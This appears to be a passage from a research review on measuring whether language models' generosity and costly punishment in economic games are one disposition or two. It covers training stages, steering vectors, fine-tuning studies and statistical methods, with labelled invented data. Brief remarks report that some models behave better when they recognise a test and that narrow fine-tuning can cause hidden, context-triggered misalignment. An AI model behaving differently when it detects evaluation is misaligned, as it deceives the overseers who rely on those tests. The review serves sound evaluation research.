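| Olmo 3 7B | The same stages in a "Think" line and an "Instruct" line, plus reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, preference training, a final alignment stage |
| Instella-MoE | Supervised fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning |

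Apertus is useful because its reinforcement learning comes before its preference training. In the other models, a change after reinforcement learning could reflect how long training has lasted rather than the reinforcement learning itself.

Olmo 3 has the most branches, but its Instruct and Think lines share part of their training. Instruct starts from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). That study also ran the Think checkpoints with their written reasoning suppressed. Reasoning before a choice lowered giving in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, and suppressing it in economic games would separate its effect from the effect of training.

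### Giving at different stages

Teo compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 in six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Teo tested each model with every combination of five temperatures, two levels of numerical compression and three descriptions of the game, for a total of 360 settings. In each setting, 24 groups of four agents played the ten-round public goods game of Herrmann and colleagues.

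Instruction tuning affected first-round contributions more than any other setting did. Teo's regression implies that instruction-tuned models contributed nearly 5 more of their 20 tokens than base models in the first round, and still about 3 more in the second half. Teo suggests that instruction tuning makes the model expect to cooperate.

Part of the gap could come from the different prompts. Teo asked the instruction-tuned models for a number, but gave the base models a text that stopped just before the amount, because base models continue text instead of following instructions. Giving the instruction-tuned models the unfinished text as well would show how much the format matters.

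In longer games, training seems to have the opposite effect. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested three checkpoints from each of seven model lineages. These were the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version after preference training or reinforcement learning. Copies of the same checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 earlier rounds. In a game where each of three players could take a loss to give points to the other two, base models gave about 54% of the time, fine-tuned models 14% and the later versions 10%.

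Some of the fall may reflect a change from nearly random choices to deliberate ones, rather than a loss of generosity. A model that chose at random would give 50% of the time, and the base models' average stayed between 53% and 54% whether a gift brought the others a lot or a little. Random choice can't fully explain the base models' behavior, since they joined a shared project about 87% of the time in another game. Still, a study that starts from base models should check that their choices respond to the payoffs before it interprets any change as a loss of generosity.

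The effect of later training also depends on whether the game repeats. In one-shot public goods games, checkpoints with preference training or reinforcement learning contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than fine-tuned ones, but in repeated games they contributed 0.8 points less often. An experimenter who measured giving in one-shot games and retaliation in repeated ones could mistake this effect of repetition for a difference between the two behaviours.

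*Coopshift* has no game with costly punishment. Its closest substitute is the change in cooperation when agents could see 40 past rounds instead of two. Cooperation fell by about 1 point in base models, 8 in fine-tuned models and 11 in the later versions. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents may withdraw cooperation after a defection and then fail to resume it. They also followed one lineage, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages. A late stage that trained the model to follow instructions raised cooperation again, but the model still lost more cooperation than its base version when it could see a longer history. At least in this lineage, the level of cooperation can therefore change separately from the response to history, though the response measured was withdrawal of cooperation, not costly punishment.

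Training may also change how willing a model is to act. Affonso cites experiments in which training with human feedback strengthened omission bias, a preference for inaction. The bias reached 45 percentage points, compared with 5 in people. In most games that allow punishment, a player who does nothing leaves the wrongdoer unharmed, so a training stage that strengthens this bias would make the model punish less without making it more forgiving. A version of the game in which the wrongdoer loses points unless the model intervenes would reveal this.

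### Punishment in Teo's games

Teo also ran the game with Herrmann and colleagues' punishment stage, but only on instruction-tuned models and with a neutral description. The experiment therefore can't show how instruction tuning changes punishment.

| Size | Last-round contribution, no punishment | Last-round contribution, with punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
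| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

When members could punish, contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens at every model size. In the human experiments, the chance to punish raised contributions by about twelve tokens. The last column helps explain the difference. In three of the six sizes, members who contributed more received more punishment, which discouraged contributing. At 32B, punishment fell mainly on low contributors, as it must to support cooperation. At 0.5B and 3B, the amount a member contributed made almost no difference to how much they were punished.

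To test whether the agents were taking revenge, as people sometimes do, Teo correlated the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it gave in the next. The correlations ranged from −0.13 to +0.12, and Teo concludes that the agents were not retaliating. The first-round results at 1.5B and 14B support this, because agents already targeted high contributors before any agent had been punished. At 7B, however, first-round punishment fell mainly on low contributors.

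The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence of independence than they seem. The punishment prompts in Teo's appendix show only what each member contributed in the current round, so an agent deciding whom to punish had no record of earlier punishment and could hardly retaliate for it. In a fair test, the prompt would include how many tokens the agent had lost to punishment in the previous round.

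Teo's software recorded a zero whenever it couldn't find a number in an agent's reply, so the amounts of punishment are lower bounds. These false zeros also shrink the targeting and retaliation figures, though Teo expects little effect because those are relative measures. If the software had failed to read a random quarter of the replies, each figure in the last column would be about a quarter closer to zero than it should be.

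The word used for punishment also affected contributions, but not consistently. Teo's main results use "deduction". In the last round, the 14B model contributed 10.7 tokens when the prompt used "punishment" and 5.9 when it used "points". This 4.8-token difference is larger than the 2.2-token difference between the model's games with and without punishment. When the prompt used "fee", the 7B model contributed slightly more than it did without punishment. Teo regards the targeting results as a secondary finding that needs replication.

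### Correlations that come from a shared trend

Even with perfect measurements, a correlation across checkpoints can be badly misleading. Suppose a developer saves five checkpoints during one training run, with these invented scores:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points given | 10 | 18 | 22 | 30 | 34 |
| Punishes | 70% | 60% | 50% | 44% | 38% |

Giving rises and punishment falls throughout, so the two scores correlate at −0.99. Any other quantity that changed steadily, such as answer length, would also correlate strongly with giving. From one checkpoint to the next, giving rises by 8, 4, 8 and 4 points, while punishment falls by 10, 10, 6 and 6. The correlation between these changes is exactly zero, because giving does not rise faster when punishment falls faster.

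Trends of this kind are normal in training, which is meant to produce steady improvement. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) defines a training run as a series of checkpoints in which the error never rises or the expected reward never falls. Two behaviours that both depend on how far training has progressed will correlate, even if they have nothing else in common.

Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other for a simpler reason. Each one starts from the weights of the one before, so an accidental shift in a score tends to persist. Let a be the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints' giving scores and b the same for punishment. If the two behaviours are unrelated and the resemblance fades steadily with distance, n checkpoints give about as much information as this many independent ones:

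effective number = n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

With 100 checkpoints and a and b both at 0.95, the effective number of checkpoints is about 5. Saving checkpoints more often hardly helps, because checkpoints saved closer together are even more alike.

*Coopshift* deals with this by calculating the difference between stages within each lineage before averaging. A study of generosity and retaliation could do the same for both scores. Each lineage would then supply one pair of numbers, such as the change in giving and the change in punishment during supervised fine-tuning, and the study would correlate these pairs across lineages. A change that all lineages share, such as a general fall in punishment, wouldn't affect the correlation. But with only seven lineages, the 95% interval would be just as wide as in a comparison of finished models.

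### Steering a model without training it

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) did this with open models playing the dictator game.

They first estimated how much each model disliked inequality, using a version of Fehr and Schmidt's model. If a dictator offers a share p of the money, the value of that offer to the dictator is:

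value = (1 − p) − g × max(1 − 2p, 0) − e × max(2p − 1, 0)

Here g is the dislike of having more than the other player, and e is the dislike of having less. Most of the models offered close to half, and nearly all the estimates of g and e were higher than is typical for people. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, so the researchers could not estimate its parameters.

Dictator games give almost no information about e, the dislike of having less that Fehr and Schmidt use to explain rejected offers, so these estimates provide little basis for predicting punishment. Below an equal split, raising the offer by 0.1 reduces the dictator's payoff by 0.1 and the inequality term by 0.2g, so it is worth doing whenever g is above 0.5. Above an equal split, a higher offer makes the dictator worse off even if e is zero. A purely selfish dictator and a very envious one would both avoid such offers, so the estimate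 of e depends only on how rarely a model makes them by chance.

Cook and colleagues steered the models with control vectors. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent", and recorded the model's activations for each prompt. The difference between the two sets of activations is a direction in the model's internal space. Adding a multiple of it to the activations during a new task pushes the model towards one description or the other. All the pairs concerned a currency trade, yet the vectors also shifted offers in the dictator game, towards zero in one direction and towards half in the other. Even Gemma 3 moved towards equal splits under extreme steering.

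Cook and colleagues did not measure punishment. Their other tasks were a second money-dividing game and a job search. Adding games that measure punishment would be easy, because researchers can apply the same vector at many strengths and plot a curve for each behaviour.

However, their particular vector would be a poor choice for this because "fair" can describe both giving and punishing, which is also a problem with persona prompts. Pairs that contrast helping a stranger with ignoring one, where the model loses nothing by helping, would be less ambiguous. The experimenter should also try random vectors of the same length, since any large disturbance might change how a model plays.

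### Training one behaviour and testing another

The closest existing training experiment shows why a control group matters. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. One version learned from 400 examples of choices that maximise its own payoff, and the other from 400 examples that gave equal weight to its own payoff and to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They then tested both versions on trust and ultimatum games, which were not in the training data.

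| | Returns money in the trust game | Rejects an unequal offer, average | Rejects 15 of 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 95% | 8% | 46% |
| Selfish version | 55% | 44% | 100% |
| Moral version | 88% | 51% | 98% |
| People | 33% | 9% | 19% |

Both versions rejected far more offers than the original model. A responder who rejected an offer received only 10 points, less than any offer in the experiment, so a selfish player should have accepted every time. Lu and colleagues explain that their moral theory also implies accepting any offer. The increase in rejections therefore doesn't follow from either set of preferences, and may come from something both training procedures shared, such as the worked calculations in the examples or the payoffs the researchers selected.

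A researcher who had only the moral version might have concluded that training a model to cooperate makes it more retaliatory. Researchers could measure how much of the change comes from fine-tuning itself by training a third version on calculations of the same length about a decision that affects nobody else.

The experiment also shows that training can fail to change the behaviour it targets. The selfish version still cooperated every time it moved first, possibly because cooperation was the profitable first move in many of its training examples. An experimenter has to confirm that the targeted behaviour changed as intended before examining other behaviours.

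Reinforcement learning offers more control over what a model learns. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained the small model Gemma 2 2B on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with several kinds of reward. One used the model's own points, and another used the two players' combined points. A third consisted only of a penalty for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. This third reward is the same whatever the model does after its partner defects, so the model's response to defection would test whether the training transfers to retaliation, though only to retaliation by withdrawing cooperation.

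Tennant and colleagues found that some of the learned strategies carried over to other games with similar payoff tables. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too alike to show that the model had learned anything general. The same objection would apply to a study that trained a model on one punishment game and tested it on another with the same wording.

Models can also learn reciprocity. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen 2.5 7B learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. The researchers repeated the training with eight random seeds, the starting numbers that determine chance events such as the order of the examples. Repeated runs are needed to measure how much the results vary by chance.

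How far training transfers seems to depend on the game. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training a model on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive tasks. Training on repeated public goods games had this effect, but training on two-player reciprocity games did not. So if training on one game changes one behaviour but not another, that is weak evidence that the two behaviours are separate.

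Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also cause misaligned behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026. If training a model to punish also made it stingy, the cause might be a general shift towards harmful behaviour rather than a specific link between punishing and giving. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common countermeasures can hide the misalignment until a particular context triggers it. Tests should therefore include prompts that resemble the training examples as well as prompts that don't.

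### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained a model on giving alone and then measured costly punishment, or the reverse. A suitable experiment would start from one instruction-tuned open model and train copies of it in four ways:

- **Giving.** The model raises a stranger's payoff when it has the chance.
- **Forgiving.** The model leaves a partner's points alone after the partner has cheated it.
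- **Punishing.** The model faces the same cheats as in the forgiving version, but removes points from them. It leaves fair partners alone, so that it doesn't simply learn to remove points.
- **Neutral control.** The model reads stories of the same length with similar numbers, but its choices affect nobody, for example which of two equally good boxes to open.

Training a model on costly choices could teach it to care less about its earnings, which would raise giving and punishing together. To avoid this, the experimenter should make choices free in training and costly only in the tests. If training on free choices doesn't change costly ones, the experimenter can add costs to the training, but then also needs a control group that learns to spend points on things that affect nobody.

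Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred examples per version can be enough to change behaviour. The examples should cover many stories and exclude all six games in the specimen set, which serves as the test. Every trained copy should play all the giving and punishing games, including versions with random draws and fair partners. It should also answer the comprehension questions again, because fine-tuning can damage a model's understanding of the rules.

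The analysis compares trained copies rather than single choices. Each kind of training needs at least eight runs, each with a different random seed and a fresh sample of examples. That makes 32 runs for one starting model and 96 for three models from different lineages. At 1,728 choices per copy, testing all 96 would take about 166,000 choices.

The three possible worlds from the first section predict different effects on the behaviour that was not part of the training:

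| Trained on | World 1: givers punish | World 2: separate | World 3: givers forgive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving | Retaliation rises | No change | Retaliation falls |
| Forgiving | Giving falls | No change | Giving rises |
| Punishing | Giving rises | No change | Giving falls |

All changes are relative to the neutral control. Comparing the forgiving and punishing versions is especially useful because they are trained on the same situations but with opposite responses. If one version gives more and the other gives less, the response they were trained on must affect giving. If giving falls equally in both, the likely cause is something they share, such as training on hundreds of stories about cheats.

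A model trained to punish might become harmful in general and so give less, which could look like World 3. Two measurements can help to tell these cases apart, because a generally harmful model should also punish partners who treated it fairly and give worse answers to questions unrelated to games.

Suppose the copies produce these average scores:

| Trained on | Generosity | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|
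| Neutral control | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Giving | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Forgiving | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Punishing | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Training on giving raised generosity by 0.25 and lowered retaliation by 0.02. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.08, the difference between two groups of eight runs has a standard error of 0.08 × √(2/8), or 0.04. The 95% interval for the effect on retaliation is about −0.11 to 0.07, so an effect nearly half as large as the one on generosity remains possible. With 24 runs per group, the interval narrows to about −0.07 to 0.03.

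Even a precise result near zero would not rule out a correlation across released models, which developers' usual training could still produce.

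## Analysing the results and deciding between one disposition and two

Suppose an experimenter has tested one model from each of 40 lineages on the six games of the specimen set. Each model has three giving scores and three retaliation scores. The analysis has to show whether the scores reflect one disposition or two, or whether the data are inconclusive. Every step of the analysis below uses the same invented results.

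### Two blocks in the correlation matrix

| | Dictator | Paid help | Known contributions | Ungrateful partner | Low offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid help | 0.55 | | | | |
| Known contributions | 0.50 | 0.45 | | | |
| Ungrateful partner | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.03 | | |
| Low offer | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.46 | |
| Free rider | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The correlations average 0.50 among the giving games, 0.40 among the punishing games and 0.10 between the two kinds. If a single disposition drove behaviour in all six games, the average between the two kinds would be about √(0.50 × 0.40), or 0.45. The averages matter more than the individual correlations, because with 40 models each correlation has a standard error of about 0.16.

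Subtracting the average correlation between kinds from the average within them measures how distinct the blocks are, here 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on 54 models and 13 psychological tasks and found no blocks (−0.02), although a comparable set of tasks gave 0.16 in people. It also compared its grouping of the tasks with all 600,600 groupings of the same sizes. That check is nearly useless with six games, because they split into two sets of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible result would come up by chance one time in ten. It is better to draw 40 lineages at random with replacement, recalculate the measure, and repeat this a few thousand times to get an interval.

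Blocks can also come from answering habits. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality test in which some statements describe a trait and others describe its opposite. People who agreed with one kind tended to disagree with the other, and their average answers to the two kinds correlated at −0.69 to −0.82. For the models the correlation was positive, at 0.61 to 0.81, so models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other too. The share of the differences between respondents that comes from answering habits is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is this correlation. This gives 81% to 90% for the models and 9% to 16% for people.

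Choices between lotteries had the same problem. Across 29 tests and tasks, the models' answers were consistent when one end of the scale, or one label, always stood for the same trait, but not when the design was balanced.

Economic games need the same balance. Half the wordings of the dictator game can ask how many points out of 100 the model gives, and half how many it keeps. Suppose a model answers 60 to the first question and 70 to the second, which means giving 30. Its gift is the average of 60 and 30, or 45. Its two raw answers average 65, which is 15 above the midpoint of 50, so it tends to name numbers that are 15 too high. Without the second question, this habit would have counted as generosity. Punishing games can likewise ask how many points to remove and how many to leave.

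### Correcting for noise

Noise pulls every correlation toward zero by a predictable amount:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

If split halves of the wordings give a reliability of 0.6 for each giving game and 0.5 for each punishing game, a true correlation of 0.5 between a giving game and a punishing game would appear as 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or 0.27. Dividing each observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two games' reliabilities corrects for this. The three block averages then become 0.83 within giving, 0.80 within punishing and 0.18 between them, so noise doesn't explain why the correlation between giving and punishing is low.

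The average over three games is more reliable than the score from any one game. Its reliability here is 0.80 for generosity and 0.72 for retaliation. The two averages correlate at 0.158. Dividing by √(0.80 × 0.72) to correct for measurement error gives a correlation of 0.21.

The correction makes the estimate larger but no more certain. The 95% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.45 before correction and from −0.21 to 0.59 after it, and even the wider interval leaves out uncertainty in the reliabilities. When scores are very unreliable, the corrected estimate can exceed 1, which is a sign that the data can't support a correction.

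Adding more models doesn't reduce the distortion either. *Estimating correlations across tasks in experimental psychology* (Yang and Rouder, 2026) simulated 200 people whose true scores on two tasks correlated at 0.7 in the population. The noisy observed scores correlated at only 0.41, and adding people would only have added more noisy points. More trials per person do help. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, a correlation of 0.78 fell to 0.33 with typical numbers of trials. For language models, adding trials mainly means adding wordings.

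A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had models rate their own habits, such as caution and long-windedness. The ratings were highly consistent, but their average correlation with people's ratings of the same models' answers to ordinary requests was only 0.09. So asking models how generous or vengeful they are is no substitute for observing how they play the games.

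### One model for families, models, checkpoints and personas

Suppose the experimenter then adds two more models from each lineage, earlier checkpoints where developers have published them, and 50 personas. A single correlation across all these data would mix several different relations. A multilevel model separates them by splitting each score into parts:

y_b = μ_b + F_b + M_b + C_b + P_b + W_b + e_b

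The subscript b stands for the behaviour, giving or punishing, and μ_b is its overall average. F_b is how far a family lies from that average, and M_b is how far a model lies from its family. C_b is the difference between a checkpoint and the finished model, and P_b is the difference between a persona and the model's default behaviour. W_b is the effect of a wording on that model, and e_b is the variation between repeats.

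Each family thus has two offsets, one for giving and one for punishing. The model treats these pairs as draws from a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation ρ_F. Models, checkpoints and personas have their own correlations, ρ_M, ρ_C and ρ_P. Because wordings and repeats have separate terms, these four correlations need no further correction for noise. Invented estimates might look like this:

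| Level | Spread of giving (SD, points) | Spread of punishing (SD, points) | Correlation | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 12 | 10 | 0.15 | 18 |
| Models within a family | 6 | 5 | 0.45 | 13.5 |
| Checkpoints of a model | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Personas in a model | 20 | 18 | −0.50 | −180 |

A study with one finished model per family combines the top two rows. Its true correlation is (18 + 13.5)/√((12² + 6²) × (10² + 5²)), or 0.21, the corrected figure found above. Pooling all the levels gives −0.28, because the personas vary most and outweigh the other levels. Milder personas would give a different pooled figure for the same models.

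Correlations in real data can shift just as much. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language combinations, general knowledge correlated at 0.84 with a score for cultural sensitivity and at −0.47 with how often attacks on the model succeeded. The correlations shrank to 0.23 and −0.03 after each model's and each language's average was subtracted. The earlier split of Li and Shirado's results by model family is another example.

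The equation needs a few additions in practice:

- Each game gets its own average and its own deviation for each model, so that a quirk of the dictator game doesn't count as generosity.
- Checkpoints get a term for the training stage. Otherwise ρ_C would mostly reflect the trend that all training runs share.
- If every model plays the same 50 personas, a further term has to allow for models playing the same persona differently.

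Analysts usually fit such a model with Bayesian software, which needs a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. Yang and Rouder compared three common priors for correlations. The inverse Wishart inflated correlations when the analyst assumed too little variation and shrank them when the analyst assumed too much. The LKJ prior hardly had this problem but took far longer to compute. With only 40 families, the choice of prior can affect the result, so a study should report results under two priors.

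### One factor or two

Factor analysis asks how few unobserved quantities could produce a set of correlations. Each of these quantities is a factor. A game's loading, λ, says how strongly its score depends on the factor:

score = λ × factor + everything else

If two games share only one factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings on it. Loadings of 0.7 and 0.6, for example, imply a correlation of 0.42. In a one-factor model, the pairwise products of six loadings must match all 15 correlations between the games. A two-factor model uses one factor for the giving games and another for the punishing games, and adds one parameter, the correlation between the factors.

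| | Data | Best single factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average among giving games | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average among punishing games | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Average between the two kinds | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The best single factor loads at about 0.70 on the giving games and 0.19 on the punishing games, so it explains giving but leaves punishing almost unexplained. In the two-factor model, the giving games load at 0.71 on one factor and the punishing games load at 0.63 on the other. The factors correlate at 0.22.

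The model with the extra parameter always fits at least as well, so the improvement has to be larger than chance would produce. The likelihood-ratio statistic, the usual measure of this improvement, is about 15.5 here, and the threshold for a 5% false positive rate is 3.8. That threshold assumes a large sample, so with 40 language models it is safer to simulate 1,000 data sets in which the single-factor model is true and count how often the statistic reaches 15.5.

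A single factor could mean that generous models punish less, as in World 3. The punishing games would then have negative loadings, and one disposition would run from giving and forgiving to keeping and punishing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 134 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Tests of refusing harmful requests and a test of answering harmless ones lay at opposite ends of one factor. Truthfulness formed another factor, almost unrelated to the first. A one-factor solution accounted for 47% of the variation across their eight benchmarks and fitted badly, while a three-factor solution accounted for 77% and fitted well.

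Tests of ability often yield one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Differences in ability could also produce a common factor in economic games, so the experimenter should check whether the factor scores correlate with the models' results on the comprehension questions.

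A factor analysis of six games with two factors chosen in advance is small, but 25 models are too few for a large one. The specimen set has 12 conditions with four variants each, which gives 48 scores and 1,128 correlations between them. Data from 25 models can contain at most 24 independent dimensions, regardless of the models' traits, so much of the apparent structure would come from the sample size. Under a common rule of thumb cited in *An Evaluation of the Replicable Factor Analytic Solutions Algorithm for Variable Selection*, a sample of 100 participants is poor and 300 is good. Smaller samples can work when loadings are high and each factor has several measures, according to research summarised in *Development and Validation of the Large Language Model Privacy Concern Assessment Questionnaire*.

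Contreras had to choose the number of factors for data from 25 models and 240 questions. A standard method suggested 19, but Contreras kept five and relied on checking whether the same factors appeared in each half of the data and after leaving out each developer's models in turn. They mostly did, but one factor changed substantially without OpenAI's four models. A study of giving and punishing should likewise repeat its two-factor analysis leaving out one developer at a time.

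### Holding payoff-maximising constant

Differences in how much weight models give to their own points could be enough to produce the correlation of 0.158. A partial correlation estimates the correlation that would remain among models that give the same weight to their own points.

The analysis needs a separate measure of how much a model values its points. Affonso measured how well 25 models find good moves in competitive games, but a model can find the highest-scoring move without valuing the points much. The scores also varied little, with competitiveness ranging from 0.28 to 0.38. A better measure is how many points a model refuses to give up for something that affects no other player, such as correcting a harmless mistake in the record of the game.

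Call this measure E, for earnings. With G for generosity and P for punishing, the partial correlation is:

r_GP given E = (r_GP − r_GE × r_PE) / √((1 − r_GE²) × (1 − r_PE²))

Suppose concern for earnings (E) correlates at −0.40 with generosity and −0.35 with retaliation. The product of these two correlations is 0.14, so controlling for E reduces the correlation between generosity and retaliation from 0.158 to (0.158 − 0.14)/√(0.84 × 0.88), or 0.02. Concern for earnings therefore seems to explain almost all of the correlation between generosity and retaliation.

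However, if the control variable is measured with noise, controlling for it can remove only part of its influence. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths that were related only because both rise in hot weather. The two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature lowered the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat lowered it only to 0.33.

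If E has a reliability of 0.6, the three corrected correlations are 0.21, −0.58 and −0.53, and the same formula gives −0.14. Generous models may therefore punish slightly less than equally money-minded models that give little, but a sample of 40 lineages is too small to distinguish −0.14 from zero.

Larger samples make a noisy control more misleading, because the influence it fails to remove becomes easier to detect. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, with 3,000 participants and a reliability of 0.8, a link that the control should have removed was still statistically significant 16% of the time instead of 5%. Persona studies can easily reach that sample size.

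If being generous partly means caring less about one's own points, controlling for that concern also removes some of the generosity. The study should therefore report the correlation with and without the control.

### Testing for the absence of a link

The correlation of 0.158 isn't significantly different from zero, but this doesn't show that giving and punishing are separate. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in nearly all of them the claim rested on a non-significant result.

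The equivalence test described earlier consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin. Both use Fisher's transformation, written here as z():

Z = (z(observed r) − z(margin)) × √(n − 3)

The upper margin is ruled out if Z is below −1.645, and the lower one if Z is above 1.645.

The margin should be set for the true correlation and then multiplied by 0.76, the factor by which the observed correlation is reduced here. A true correlation of 0.5 would be observed as 0.38. If a single disposition explained behaviour in all six games, the two average scores would correlate at 0.71, given how strongly games of the same kind correlate.

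| Positive link to exclude | How it would appear | Z | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disposition behind all six games | 0.71 | −4.39 | Yes |
| True correlation of 0.5 | 0.38 | −1.46 | No |
| True correlation of 0.3 | 0.23 | −0.44 | No |

Before controlling for earnings, the analyst can rule out negative correlations of 0.3 or stronger. The invented study therefore shows that one disposition isn't enough, but not that generosity and retaliation are independent. If the analyst hadn't shrunk the margin, they would have compared 0.158 with 0.5, obtained a Z of −2.37 and wrongly ruled out a true correlation of 0.5. With scores this noisy, ruling out a true correlation of 0.3 would take about 163 lineages.

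When theory gives no basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. That is an observed correlation of about 0.43 for 40 lineages and 0.59 for 20. This rule suits the question badly, because a smaller study gets a wider margin, and researchers could conclude that two behaviours are separate only because the margin is wide. A true correlation of 0.3 is a more useful limit, because below it generosity accounts for less than 9% of the variation in retaliation, which is too little for a developer to infer one from the other.

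### Whether the games measure the same thing in models and people

The human correlations are a fair comparison only if the games measure the same dispositions in both groups. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, define it with an equation like the one for factor analysis:

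score on game i = α_i + λ_i × disposition + noise

Full invariance means that a person and a model with the same disposition would have the same distribution of scores. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* sets out three weaker levels. Configural invariance requires the same games to belong to the same factors. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings λ, and allows researchers to compare how dispositions vary together. Scalar invariance adds equal starting points α, which researchers need before they can treat a difference in average scores as a difference in the disposition. They therefore need scalar invariance to claim that models are more generous than people, but only metric invariance to claim that generosity is as weakly linked to retaliation in models as in people.

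The same underlying correlation can produce different observed correlations in people and models if a game's loading differs between them. Suppose generosity and retaliation correlate at 0.5 in both groups, and the punishing game has a loading of 0.63 in both. If the dictator game has a loading of 0.7 in people but only 0.3 in models, because many models split the money equally by default, the observed correlation between the two games is 0.22 in people and 0.09 in models.

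Recent results give good reason to doubt that human factors carry over to language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reviews studies in which factor models of human personality fitted language models' answers poorly, though tests designed for models did better. In Hou and colleagues' data, two memory tests, digit span and n-back, correlated at 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models, and the models' scores were too reliable for noise to explain the difference. Digit span and the Stroop test, in which one has to ignore a distracting word, correlated at 0.06 in people but 0.44 in models. The correlation between giving and punishing could likewise be weaker or stronger in models than in people.

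*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) goes further and argues that language models don't meet the assumptions of factor analysis. But a bad fit doesn't prove that the disposition is absent. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats a collapsed factor structure as a strong warning, but points out that the method could be at fault.

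Invariance may also be too strict a requirement. *GYROval* notes that a widely used index of human values fails tests of invariance across countries, and that some researchers, including the index's creator, reject the requirement.

Forty models are too few for a formal test of invariance, but there are enough personas for one. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people's personality answers with those of models imitating them. Whether the structure matched depended on the model and on what the prompt said about the person. For economic games, a few hundred people would have to play from the same written prompts as the models. Otherwise a difference between people and models could come from the text version of a game, a limitation that Hou and colleagues acknowledge in their comparison.

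Invariance can fail between models too. In Teo's games, the main targets of punishment changed with model size, so the same amount spent on punishment could mean different things in larger and smaller models. Comparing the correlation matrices of the two groups is a rough check.

An experimenter can still find out whether giving and punishing are linked in models. This requires games whose results correlate across models when they are meant to measure the same disposition. Invariance between people and models matters only for the further claim that models resemble people in this respect.

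### What each pattern of results supports

| Result | What it supports | Rival explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Games correlate within each kind, and the equivalence test rules out a link between kinds | Two dispositions | A curved relation, or opposite relations within and between families that cancel |
| All games correlate positively, one factor fits, and the link survives the control for earnings | One disposition: givers punish | A noisy control, an answering habit or differences in ability |
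| Giving games correlate negatively with punishing games | One disposition if the link is strong: givers forgive | Some models recognise the test and behave better in it |
| Giving and punishing correlate, but not once concern for earnings is constant | A shared concern for earnings | The control removed part of generosity itself |
| Games correlate within each kind, but the equivalence test is inconclusive | More than one disposition if the single-factor model fails; independence undecided | Any link inside the confidence interval |
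| Games of the same kind hardly correlate, though each is reliable | Separate habits for each game | The games were badly chosen |
| Scores are unreliable | Nothing about dispositions | Wording effects hide any link |
| Models and personas give different correlations | The answer depends on the unit of comparison | Personas reproduce a stereotype |

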